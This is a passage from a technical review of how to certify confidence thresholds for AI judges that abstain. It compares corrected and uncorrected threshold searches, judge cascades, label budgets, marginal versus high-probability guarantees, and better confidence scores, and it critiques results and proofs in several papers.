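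A large grid can work with enough data. *I-CALM* (2026) asked GPT-5 mini trivia questions, had it state its confidence in each answer, and tested 101 preset thresholds on about 2,850 calibration answers, using exact binomial bounds at δ = 5%. For a 20% error target, the corrected search certified thresholds that covered 16% to 25% of the remaining questions, depending on the prompt. For a 10% target, it certified no thresholds.

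The paper attributes this failure to the size of the calibration set and the correction. The model's mistakes probably mattered at least as much, because even with the correction, the minimum was only 73 accepted answers. With the plainest of the three prompts, 13% of answers were wrong even among the most confident fifth.

### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the correction by testing fewer thresholds. They sort the labelled items by confidence and test the threshold in the middle. If it passes, they search the lower half of the range, and if it fails, they search the upper half, again starting in the middle. With N labelled items, the search takes log₂ N steps, rounded up, and they divide δ by that number.

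With 500 labels, a binary search over thresholds runs 9 tests, compared with up to 500 for a full grid that includes every score. At α = δ = 10%, the binary search needs at least 43 accepted items to certify a threshold, and the full grid needs at least 81. With 200 accepted items, the binary search allows 10 disagreements and the full grid allows 6.

Their proof applies the bound for a fixed threshold to every threshold on the path, although the labels determine which thresholds those are. The proof can be fixed if the risk never falls as the threshold gets lower. When a good threshold fails, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all good, so it can no longer certify a bad one. An error therefore has to happen on the path the search would take if every good threshold passed and every bad one failed. That path doesn't depend on the test results, and with 500 labels it has only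 nine thresholds, so dividing δ by nine is enough. If the risk is not monotonic, different samples can lead the search to many different bad thresholds, and dividing by nine may not be enough.

A binary search can also lose coverage. In *CascadeFilter*, a system for filtering documents with language models, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that the test results may not be monotonic even when the true risk is. An unlucky failure at the first step rules out the lower half of the thresholds. As printed, the algorithm also returns the last threshold it visited, together with its bound, even if that threshold failed. A team should instead keep the lowest threshold that passed.

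Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated an image classifier with about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, at δ = 0.1%. For a 1% error target, they report 78.6% coverage and an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate. That bound looks too low, because their figures imply 31 errors among about 3,910 accepted calibration images. The exact bound for that result is about 1.5% when δ is divided among 13 steps. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 12%, so coverage at the stated confidence would probably be lower than they report.

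### A judge with two thresholds

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* provides the clearest measurement of how much coverage an AI judge loses under a full correction. Badshah and colleagues had judges decide whether another model's answer to a factual question was correct. The judge first gives a verdict from memory, which stands if the judge's confidence reaches a first threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web with the original question, and the judge tries again using the top three results. The second verdict stands if the judge's confidence reaches a second threshold. If it doesn't, the judge abstains.

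Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ-Open), PopQA and HotpotQA. They randomly split each set in half 100 times, using 1,000 questions to choose the thresholds and the other 1,000 to test them, with δ = 5%. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled the answers for correctness instead of people, by comparing each one with a reference answer.

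For each pair of thresholds, the method pools the verdicts from both attempts and computes one exact upper bound. It searches every pair of scores in the calibration data, which can mean 1,000 × 1,000 pairs, and keeps the pair with the most coverage among those whose bound is at most α.

The main results do not correct for this search. An appendix repeats the search for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, with δ divided by the number of pairs. Each cell shows coverage without the correction, then with it.

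| Target risk α | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |

The minimum number of labels explains little of the lost coverage. At α = 20% and δ = 5%, searching over a million pairs raises the minimum from 14 accepted items to 76, out of 1,000. The wider margin required between the observed error rate and α matters much more. If the judge accepts all 1,000 calibration items, a single fixed pair passes at an observed error rate of about 18%, but the corrected search requires about 13%. With nothing rejected, the judge's error rate on PopQA is 12%, which passes either way, but on NQ-Open it is 22%, so the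 judge has to abstain on some items to get below 13%.

Abstaining makes the test stricter because fewer accepted items remain. At 24% coverage, the judge's error rate on NQ-Open is about 13%. With 240 accepted items and α = 20%, the uncorrected test allows 37 errors (15%), so the judge passes. The corrected test allows only 17 (7%), so the judge fails.

### What the uncorrected search guarantees

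The proof by Badshah and colleagues covers a single pair of thresholds only if the team names it before seeing the labels. A pair selected by searching may have scored well by luck. The usual argument adds up the chance of error for every pair searched, but with a 5% chance for each of a million pairs, the resulting limit on the total chance of error is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the selected pair.

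Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that certifying the selected pair requires a correction. They defend the uncorrected search on the grounds that the average error on the test questions stayed at or below the target in every configuration, and that Bonferroni is very loose when neighbouring thresholds select almost the same items. They expect that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures.

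The first argument is weaker than it looks because an average over 100 splits doesn't measure how often the risk exceeds α, which is promised to happen for at most 5% of calibration sets. On PopQA at α = 10%, the average test error was 9%. Across the experiments, the standard deviation between splits was typically one to two percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of one point would put 16% of splits above the target, and two points would put 31% above it. Some of that spread is noise from the test set, which would contribute about one point by itself with 870 accepted verdicts. The true failure rate could therefore be below 5% or well above it.

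The second argument is right about the direction. Pairs with a risk far above the target will almost never pass, however many the search includes, so the selected pair's risk is unlikely to exceed α by much. But searching over two thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result than searching over one, because pairs with the same coverage can differ in which verdicts they accept. For example, a strict first threshold with a loose second one can have the same coverage as the reverse but accept different verdicts.

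Uncorrected searches can fail in theory even when the guarantee covers only average risk. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an example with independent data in which a full scan exceeds its target for average risk. Their scan uses a smaller safety margin than an exact upper bound would, so we can't infer from it how often the search by Badshah and colleagues fails.

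It seems fair to treat the uncorrected coverage as an estimate of the coverage the judge can achieve at roughly the target risk, but a team that needs the stated 95% confidence can't rely on it.

### Searching pairs with a smaller correction

The simplest way to correct for fewer than a million pairs is to set a coarse grid beforehand, for example ten values for each threshold. He et al. go further and combine Bonferroni with fixed-sequence testing.

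Their system also has two thresholds. A small model first reads a short extract from each document, then the whole document if its confidence is too low. If it is still unsure, a much more expensive model decides. Their grid has up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second. For each value of the first threshold, they test the second from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. Each of these 32 sequences gets an error level of δ/32, so adding values for the second threshold costs nothing. (Their labels come from the expensive model, so the guarantee is about agreement with it.)

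The next table applies these options to a judge with 820 accepted items, α = 20% and δ = 5%, using the normal approximation to the exact test.

| Search | Error level for each test | Highest observed error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | 5% | about 17.7% |
| 32 sequences of 64 pairs | 0.16% | about 15.9% |
| 100 preset pairs | 0.05% | about 15.4% |
| 2,048 preset pairs | 0.0024% | about 14.3% |
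| 1,000,000 pairs | 0.000005% | about 12.6% |

Testing all 2,048 pairs in 32 sequences requires a smaller margin than testing 100 pairs with a plain Bonferroni correction. To use this method for a judge that abstains, the team would have to start each sequence at a pair that accepts enough items, or many sequences would end at their first test.

### Cascades of judges

A cascade has several thresholds too, but Jung and colleagues calibrate them one at a time. They set the first judge's threshold using all the labelled items, remove the items that judge accepts, and calibrate the second judge on the rest. They calibrate the third judge on the items that neither of the first two accepted.

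With three judges, each is tested at δ/3. The cascade's risk is an average of the three judges' risks, weighted by how many items each accepts, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's risk does. The chance of that is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ, provided each judge's guarantee holds despite the reused labels.

At α = δ = 10%, each judge needs at least 33 accepted items, so 99 are needed for all three to accept anything. Later judges may not reach 33. If the first two judges accept 400 of 500 labelled items, only 100 remain for the third, and the first two had low confidence on those.

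Much of the lost coverage comes from splitting up the items. Suppose the three judges accept 150, 100 and 80 calibration items, 330 in all. A single judge with 330 accepted items could have 25 disagreements and still pass at δ = 10%. Testing the three groups separately, each at 10%, would allow 9, 5 and 4 disagreements, a total of 18, because small groups need wider margins. Dividing δ by three lowers the limits to 8, 4 and 2, a total of 14.

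The team could instead pool all 330 items and test the cascade as a whole, as Badshah and colleagues do with their two attempts. With 20 preset combinations of thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, the pooled test would allow 19 disagreements. The guarantee would cover only the cascade's overall risk, so one judge could exceed the target if the others made up for it. Separate tests are designed to prevent this.

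A cascade needs extra labels but makes judging cheaper. On ChatArena with an 80% agreement target, Jung and colleagues covered 77.6% of items for 21.5% of the cost of running GPT-4 on every item. Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model cut the cost to 12.6% and coverage to 68.3%. A cascade is therefore most attractive when a team has very many items to judge, because the team pays for the calibration labels once and saves money on every item after that.

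## How much coverage survives with a few hundred labels?

In the worked example below, the judge could handle 44% of items at a 90% agreement target if the team knew the judge's risk exactly. With 500 labels, the team can typically certify about 26%, and with 200 labels it usually can't certify anything. The loss of coverage depends heavily on how far that risk is below the target. On an easy task or at a loose target, 200 labels can give almost as much coverage as 1,500.

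### A worked example

Suppose a judge's disagreement risk rises in a straight line with its coverage c:

$$R(c) = 0.02 + 0.18c.$$

The risk is close to 2% for the most confident verdicts and reaches 20% if the judge never abstains. A team that knew this line and had a target risk of 10% would set the threshold where R(c) = 0.10, which gives a coverage of 0.08/0.18, or 44%.

A real team has to leave a margin. If it labels N random items, about Nc of them are accepted at coverage c. With δ = 10%, the normal approximation to the exact test then requires

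$$0.02 + 0.18c + 1.28\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{Nc}} \leq 0.10.$$

The middle column of the table shows the largest c that satisfies this condition. A threshold at that coverage has about a 50% chance of passing, because the observed disagreement rate is above the true risk about half the time. The last column shows the largest coverage with an 80% chance of passing, calculated with the sample-size formula.

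| Total labels | Coverage, even chance | Coverage, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | none |
| 500 | about 26% | none |
| 1,000 | about 33% | about 23% |
| 2,000 | about 37% | about 31% |
| 5,000 | about 40% | about 36% |
| 10,000 | about 41% | about 39% |
| Unlimited | 44% | 44% |

The first few thousand labels add the most coverage. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels adds about 11 points, and the next 8,000 add about 5. Once the calibration set is large, quadrupling the labels roughly halves the remaining loss of coverage.

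Small calibration sets do so badly because a stricter threshold accepts fewer labels, which widens the margin and requires an even stricter threshold. With 500 labels, a threshold at 44% coverage accepts about 222 of them, and the margin is 2.6 points. The team then needs a threshold with a risk of 7.4%, which covers only 30% of items. That threshold accepts only 150 labels, so the margin widens to 3.1 points and the team has to move to 27% coverage. Repeating the calculation brings coverage down to about 26%, where it settles.

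With 200 labels, the team never settles on a threshold. The margin at 44% coverage is 4.1 points, so the team has to cut coverage to 22%. The margin there is 5.8 points, so the team has to cut coverage again, to 12%, and the next cut leaves about two accepted labels. The normal approximation is crude for samples this small, but the exact test leads to the same conclusion. No single threshold passes in more than about 40% of samples of this size.

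Under the normal approximation, the team needs about 350 labels before any threshold has an even chance of passing. With 500 labels, the threshold most likely to pass covers about 13% of items and passes the exact test in only about 69% of samples.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues criticise fixed-sequence testing for meeting its target by rejecting many items. In this example, the rejections come from the margin, which the team would need even if it tested only one threshold. Fixed-sequence testing can add to the rejections, but a looser search rule wouldn't much help a team with 200 labels.

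### Results with 500 labels

Jung and colleagues report much better coverage than the worked example suggests. They calibrated their cascade of three judges on 500 labels each for summaries and ChatArena, and on 392 for Auto-J, a smaller dataset. They set δ = 10% and used 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4 alone, whose threshold was tuned to the observed disagreement rate with no margin. "Success" again means the share of splits that reached the target.

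| Dataset | Agreement target | Cascade: coverage | Success | GPT-4, no margin: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

On these figures, the guarantee barely reduces coverage, and on ChatArena the cascade covers slightly more than the tuned GPT-4. But the cascade uses three judges and the tuned GPT-4 is only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect on coverage. A fair test would run the same cascade with and without the margin, which the paper doesn't report.

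GPT-4 was also the best of the three judges when tuned alone. Without a margin, GPT-3.5 covered 9.4% of summaries and Mistral-7B covered 5.6%. On ChatArena, Mistral-7B had no coverage alone, but in the cascade it made 23.7% of the accepted verdicts and GPT-3.5 made 58.8%.

Coverage falls steadily as the target gets stricter.

| Agreement target | Summaries: coverage | ChatArena: coverage |
|---|---|---|
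| 70% | 96% | 100% |
| 75% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 78% | 79% |
| 85% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 56% | 48% |
| 95% | 29% | not reported |

On summaries, raising the target from 85% to 90% costs 12 points of coverage, and raising it from 90% to 95% costs 27.

The judges in these experiments, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, date from 2023 and early 2024. Current models are far more capable, but they won't necessarily reach much higher coverage on preference data, where people often disagree. Jin and colleagues used the same budget of 500 labels with newer judges, including GPT-OSS-120B from 2025, and got lower coverage on summaries and Chatbot Arena at an 85% target. No experiment in this section used a leading 2026 model as the judge.

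### An average too close to the target

On ChatArena, the cascade's agreement with the human labels averaged 85.8% at the 85% target. It is hard to see how 500 labels could produce an average that close to the target.

At 63.2% coverage, 500 labels contain about 316 accepted items. With a true risk near 15%, the observed disagreement rate in a sample of that size has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{316}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

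The procedure picks its threshold using the observed rate, so an error in that rate shifts the threshold's true risk by almost the same amount. Agreement should therefore vary by about two points from split to split. For the procedure to succeed in 90% of splits, average agreement would have to be about 87.6%, which is 2.6 points above the target.

The reported figures imply far less variation. If agreement follows a bell curve with an average of 85.8%, and 91% of splits reach 85%, its standard deviation is only 0.6 points. A calibration set would need about 3,600 accepted items, or about 5,700 labels in total, to get a standard deviation that small, but the ChatArena data has only 5,200 items. The range is also too narrow. All 1,000 splits in the chart by Jung and colleagues fall between 84.3% and 87.3%, a range of 3 points, while 1,000 splits with a standard deviation of 2 points would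 typically cover a range of about 13.

The published algorithm should be even more conservative, because it tests each judge separately at δ = 3.3%. The average split has about 75 accepted items for Mistral-7B, 186 for GPT-3.5 and 55 for GPT-4. At a target risk of 15%, the exact test allows 5, 18 and 3 disagreements respectively. That totals 26 out of 316, or 8.2%, so average agreement should be near 92%. Nearly every split should then reach 85% agreement, instead of 91% of splits.

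A very coarse grid of thresholds could explain the narrow range, since most splits would yield the same threshold. But it could not explain the average, because a threshold with a true risk of 14.2% would rarely pass. Even if the team pooled all 316 items and ran one test at δ = 10%, such a threshold would pass only about 15% of the time.

The same pattern appears at an 80% target, where the cascade averaged 80.2% agreement and met the target in 90.5% of splits. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. In the same table, GPT-4 judging every item averaged 77.8% agreement and reached 80% in 13.9% of splits, which implies about 2 points. It is hard to see why agreement would vary over ten times as much for GPT-4 on all items as for the cascade on a subset. All of these estimates assume a bell curve, so a very lopsided distribution could account for some of the difference.

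The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Using more labels than the stated 500 would not be enough to explain it, given the size of the dataset. It seems more likely that the code differed from the published algorithm, or that the tables don't summarise the splits the way the text describes. Running the published algorithm on the same data could settle the question.

This limits how far a team can rely on the coverage figures, though it doesn't affect the mathematics of the guarantee. In the ChatArena experiments, the cascade averaged about 91% agreement only when coverage fell to 48%. If the published algorithm needs about 92% agreement to certify an 85% target with 500 labels, it would probably cover less than half of the items, instead of 63%.

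### From 200 labels to 1,500

For *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set directly. They used 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their 2,000 questions per dataset for calibration, with Qwen3-8B judging its own answers and δ = 5%. The table shows average coverage at four of their settings. (These thresholds come from the uncorrected search, so a full correction would lower the coverage.)

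| Labels | TriviaQA, α = 10% | TriviaQA, α = 15% | HotpotQA, α = 15% | HotpotQA, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 81% | 25% | 55% |
| 500 | 54% | 89% | 41% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 91% | 49% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 66% | 92% | 53% | 77% |

Coverage gains shrink quickly as labels are added, as in the worked example. On HotpotQA at α = 15%, going from 200 to 500 labels adds 16 points of coverage. The next 500 labels add 8 points, and the last 500 add 4.

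The margin explains much of this. With 200 labels and 25% coverage, the test has about 50 accepted items and passes only if the observed error rate is at most 6%. With 500 labels and 41% coverage, the limit on the observed error rate is about 11%, by a normal approximation. It rises to about 12% with 1,000 labels and about 13% with 1,500. It cannot exceed 15%, however large the calibration set.

At a target risk of 10%, coverage on TriviaQA rises from 38% to 66% as the calibration set grows, a 28-point gain as large as the one on HotpotQA at 15%. Badshah and colleagues describe TriviaQA coverage as stable across calibration sizes, but that is true only at target risks of 15% and above. The number of labels can therefore matter a great deal even on an easy dataset if the target is strict enough.

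At the strictest settings, more labels may not raise average coverage. On HotpotQA at α = 10%, coverage is 3% with 200 labels and 4% with each of the larger sets. Results on individual splits probably differ more between set sizes than these averages do. A threshold needs at least 29 accepted items to pass at these settings, which is 14.5% of a 200-item calibration set, so with average coverage of 3%, probably at most about one split in five certified anything. With 1,500 labels, 29 items are 2% of the set, so many more splits could have certified a small amount of coverage.

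A better judge can cover more items even with fewer labels. On HotpotQA at α = 15%, Qwen3-14B covered 64% of items with 1,000 labels, while Qwen3-8B covered 53% with 1,500. On TriviaQA at α = 10%, the figures were 78% and 66%. But the larger judge had no advantage when evaluating answers from Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA at α = 15%, where both judges covered 31%.

### A stricter error level acts like fewer labels

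Cutting δ from 5% to 1% should reduce coverage about as much as discarding half of the labels, because both widen the margin by about the same factor. Under the normal approximation, the margin is proportional to 1.645/√n at δ = 5% and to 2.326/√n at δ = 1%, where n is the number of accepted items, so the lower δ makes the margin 1.41 times as wide. Halving n widens it by a factor of √2, which is also about 1.41.

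Badshah and colleagues ran both experiments, and the results agree well with this prediction. They did not make the comparison themselves.

| Dataset and target risk | 1,000 labels, δ = 5% | 1,000 labels, δ = 1% | 500 labels, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 5% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 63% | 53% | 54% |
| TriviaQA, 15% | 91% | 87% | 89% |
| HotpotQA, 10% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| HotpotQA, 15% | 49% | 37% | 41% |
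| HotpotQA, 20% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| HotpotQA, 25% | 96% | 93% | 92% |

The last two columns differ by at most four points. The relative difference is largest at very low coverage, where the normal approximation is least accurate and the minimum number of accepted items matters most.

A team with 1,000 labels needs about 2,000 in total to move from 95% to 99% confidence without losing coverage. Moving from 90% to 95% confidence takes about 65% more labels. Both figures assume that the judge and the target stay the same.

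### Why easy tasks and loose targets need fewer labels

The worked example can also show how the cost depends on the task. Write the risk as R(c) = a + bc, where a is the risk on the judge's most confident verdicts and b is how fast the risk rises with coverage. A threshold at coverage c has an even chance of passing if

$$N \geq \frac{z^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{c\,(\alpha - a - bc)^2},$$

where z is 1.28 for δ = 10%. A very low c makes the right-hand side large because the judge accepts few items. A high c makes it large because little margin is left. The right-hand side is smallest when c = (α − a)/(3b), where the risk has used up a third of the gap between a and α. Substituting this value gives the smallest calibration set with an even chance of certifying anything:

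$$N_{\min} \approx \frac{27}{4} \cdot \frac{z^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,b}{(\alpha - a)^3}.$$

Because the gap α − a is cubed in the denominator, a small change in the target can greatly change the number of labels needed. Halving the gap leaves half as much room for a margin, so the team needs four times as many accepted items. The team also has to use a threshold with half the coverage, so it needs twice as many labels for each accepted item. The calibration set must therefore be eight times as large.

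The next table applies the formula to the judge from the worked example, with δ = 10%. All the label counts in the table are approximate, as is the coverage with 500 labels.

| Agreement target | Highest possible coverage | Coverage with 500 labels | Labels needed to certify anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | none | 3,500 |
| 90% | 44% | 26% | 350 |
| 85% | 72% | 57% | 115 |
| 80% | 100% | 86% | 55 |

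Tightening the target from 90% to 95% requires ten times as many labels. Relaxing it to 85% lets the team certify about 46% coverage with the 200 labels that were useless at 90%.

An easier task has a similar effect. Suppose the judge's overall risk is 10% instead of 20%, so that R(c) = 0.02 + 0.08c, and the agreement target is 90%. The team can typically certify about 54% coverage with 200 labels and about 75% with 500. If the overall risk is 5%, a threshold that accepts everything has an even chance of passing with about 65 labels. That threshold gives full coverage, so more labels can only raise the chance of passing.

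With web search, Qwen3-8B answered about 16% of all TriviaQA questions incorrectly. The judge could therefore accept every answer and stay about four points below a target risk of 20%, and its coverage with 200 labels was 96%. On HotpotQA, the overall error rate was 24%, so the judge had to abstain on some questions to meet the same target, and its coverage with 200 labels was only 55%.

A straight line is a simplification. If the confidence score ranks items poorly, the gap α − a may be very small or negative. If it is negative, no threshold meets the target, and more labels won't help.

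### When more labels stop helping

Kotte found many such cases in experiments on 716 configurations. The datasets had 400 to 3,610 items, so calibrating on 10% of each left 40 to 361 labels. The table shows the share of configurations each bound certified as the calibration share grew, averaged over three random splits.

| Calibration share | Simple Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
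| 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

These figures are shares of configurations that passed at all, so they are not directly comparable with coverage, but they show the same diminishing returns. The betting test's rate rises by 6.3 points as the calibration share goes from 10% to 40%, and by only 1.4 points from 40% to 70%.

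A tighter bound can also make up for a shortage of labels. The betting test certified more configurations with 25% of the data than the simple Hoeffding bound did with 70%.

Even with 70% of the data, at least 88% of configurations failed under every bound, mostly because their error rates were far above the target. On NQ-Open, the largest of the eight datasets, the models got about 80% of the questions wrong on average, and none of the bounds certified anything at a target risk of 20%.

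The configurations that passed usually kept most of their coverage. With 60% of the data used for calibration, those certified by simple Hoeffding abstained on 7.6% of test items on average, and those certified by the betting test on 11.5%. Most were JSON extraction tasks, where a team needed enough labels to pass the test but rarely had to give up much coverage.

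## Can a weaker promise, a better confidence score or targeted labelling cut the budget?

All three can cut the budget. For a 90% agreement target, a weaker, marginal guarantee lowers the minimum from 22 accepted items to 10, but nearly half of all calibration sets may then produce a threshold that misses the target. The other two methods keep the full guarantee. A better confidence score raises coverage, though training one also takes labels. Targeted labelling covers only the items on which the judge is confident. In the previous section's example, it lets a team certify about 29% coverage with 200 labels, while a team that labels 200 random items usually can't certify any.

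### A guarantee that holds on average

SCOPE, the method by Badshah and colleagues that offers a marginal guarantee, computes a total for each confidence threshold over the calibration items it accepts. Each verdict that agrees with the human label subtracts α, and each disagreement adds 1 − α. The threshold passes if its total is at most −1. SCOPE then selects the lowest threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones failed.

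At α = 10%, an agreement lowers the total by 0.1 and a disagreement raises it by 0.9. Ten agreements bring the total to −1, so ten accepted items can be enough. With k disagreements among n accepted items, the total is k − αn, and the rule becomes

$$\frac{k+1}{n} \leq \alpha.$$

The team adds one imaginary disagreement to the count, because the judge might be wrong on the next item, and checks whether the resulting rate is at most α.

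| Disagreements | Accepted items, SCOPE | Accepted items, exact test at δ = 10% | Chance that a 10% risk passes SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 35% |
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 39% |
| 2 | 30 | 52 | 41% |
| 4 | 50 | 78 | 43% |

The last column shows the drawback of the smaller samples. A threshold with a risk slightly above 10% passes almost as often as the column shows, while the exact test keeps that chance below 10%. Without the exact test, the chance approaches 50% as samples get larger, because one extra disagreement hardly changes the disagreement rate.

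Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows average coverage at α = 10% over 1,000 random splits.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
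| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average disagreement rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every cell. Without abstention it would have been between 12% and 27%.

When the average risk is this close to the target, many individual splits exceed it. Badshah and colleagues report the spread for Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge. On MT-Bench, its average risk was 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 47% of splits were above the 10% target. Some of the spread is noise from the finite test sets. Less noise would make the overshoots smaller but, because the average is so near the target, would not make them much rarer.

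The same thing happens in other uses of marginal guarantees. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which the highest score among 5,000 control examples becomes the threshold for a test. The false-positive rate averages 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%, across possible sets of control examples, but the true rate is at or below that average for only 63% of those sets.

An organisation that runs hundreds of evaluations, each with its own calibration set, might reasonably accept a promise about the average risk. Some of its thresholds will have a risk of 8% and others 12%, but the total number of wrong verdicts will come out near the target. A team that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year could be above the target for the whole year, with no other thresholds to offset the excess.

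### Do high-probability methods reject too much?

To support their criticism that such methods reject too many items, Badshah and colleagues ran the method from *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench at α = 10%. Its coverage was 17% to 23%, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE with the same four judges.

This comparison changes both the confidence score and the guarantee. It used a version of *Trust or Escalate* that measured confidence by counting votes among five simulated annotators, so the score could only be 60%, 80% or 100%. In effect, the test could accept only unanimous items. The original *Trust or Escalate* mainly averages probabilities instead, which ranks items much more finely.

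A rough calculation for Llama-3.1-70B can separate the effect of the confidence score from that of the guarantee. SCOPE covered 7% of items at a 5% target and 54% at a 10% target. Interpolating between those figures suggests that the exact test, with SCOPE's confidence score and 1,000 labels, would cover about 35% at δ = 10%. *Trust or Escalate* covered 17%, so about half of the gap between it and SCOPE's 54% probably comes from the score and half from the stronger guarantee.

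Jung and colleagues had already answered this criticism. Their guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, while marginal methods control the risk only on average. Coverage is lower because the guarantee is stronger. A team that finds 90% confidence too expensive can also keep the exact test and raise δ. At δ = 35%, the exact test needs only ten agreements, the same as SCOPE, and the team still knows that its guarantee has at most a 35% chance of failing.

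### The average guarantee is weaker than stated

A small counterexample disproves SCOPE's main theorem as stated. The theorem is that, over many calibration sets, at most a share α of the accepted verdicts will be wrong.

Suppose a judge gives every item the same confidence and is wrong on 15% of items. A team labels ten items and uses SCOPE with α = 10%. There is a 20% chance that all ten verdicts match the labels, in which case the judge accepts every verdict. Otherwise, it abstains on every item. When it does accept verdicts, an average of 15% are wrong.

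No rule that ever accepts anything could keep this promise for every judge, because a bad judge will sometimes get a lucky sample. With the exact test, the same judge would need 22 agreements in a row to pass, which happens 2.8% of the time, and its accepted verdicts would then have a 15% risk too. This doesn't break the exact test's promise, which is only that such passes are rare.

The proof mistakenly treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items after those items have determined the threshold. The team chose the threshold because it gave good results on the calibration items, an advantage the new item lacks. SCOPE takes both the rule and this mistaken step from *LEC* (2025), a method for deciding when to accept a model's answers.

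*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that the usual proof needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. SCOPE's total falls with each agreement and rises with each disagreement, so it needs a correction, which is missing. The size of that correction depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when the team leaves out a single item.

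The correction can be small. Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, and without it the accuracy of accepted predictions was only just below the 90% target. The 0.006 is an average over all items, so at 50% coverage it would allow up to 1.2 percentage points of extra risk among the accepted ones. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with a grid of m thresholds and n labels, the excess loss is at most of the order of √(log m / n), so quadrupling the labels halves this limit.

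With few labels the problem could be serious, and it may not show in the published results. Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE stays within a 10% target even with 50 calibration labels, averaging 5.7% to 7.6% risk. They also report average risks of 0.0% in settings where coverage was 0.0%, so they seem to assign zero risk to a split in which the judge abstains on everything. Calculated that way, the average risk of the useless judge above is 3%.

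Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give average guarantees that hold for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. One guarantee limits the average loss per accepted item in a batch, counting the loss as zero if no items are accepted. Bai and Jin also warn that the risk among accepted items alone is hard to control with a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

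### A better confidence score

The exact test is valid with any confidence score fixed in advance, so a team can improve the score without weakening the guarantee. Only the order of the items affects coverage. If a judge's confidence is always 20 points too high, the team ends up with a higher threshold and the same coverage. AUROC, which measures ranking, is therefore a better guide to coverage than calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

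**Simulated Annotators.** Jung and colleagues run the judge N times on each item. Each prompt contains K comparisons with the choices that one human annotator made, so that the judge imitates that person. The confidence is the highest average probability for either answer:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

If the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves towards 50%. With N = K = 5, the method uses 25 labelled examples and five runs of the judge per item. The team has to keep those examples out of the calibration set, because the judge sees their labels.

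Imitating real people may not be the main reason this works. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples with random labels, AUROC on AlpacaEval still rose from 0.64 to 0.71, compared with 0.72 for real labels. On summaries, random labels barely raised AUROC (0.731 to 0.734), while real ones raised it to 0.755.

**Bidirectional Preference Entropy.** Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Badshah and colleagues show the judge both orders and average the two probabilities that it prefers answer A, giving p̄. The uncertainty score is

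$$s(x) = -\big[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\big].$$

If the judge prefers A with probability 95% in both orders, s is 0.20, which is low. If the probability falls from 95% to 15% when the answers swap places, the average is 55% and s is 0.69, almost the maximum. The improvement comes from asking the judge in both orders, because the average probability alone would rank the items the same way as the entropy formula.

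The table compares each method with the judge's plain probability for its preferred answer.

| Judge and data | Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
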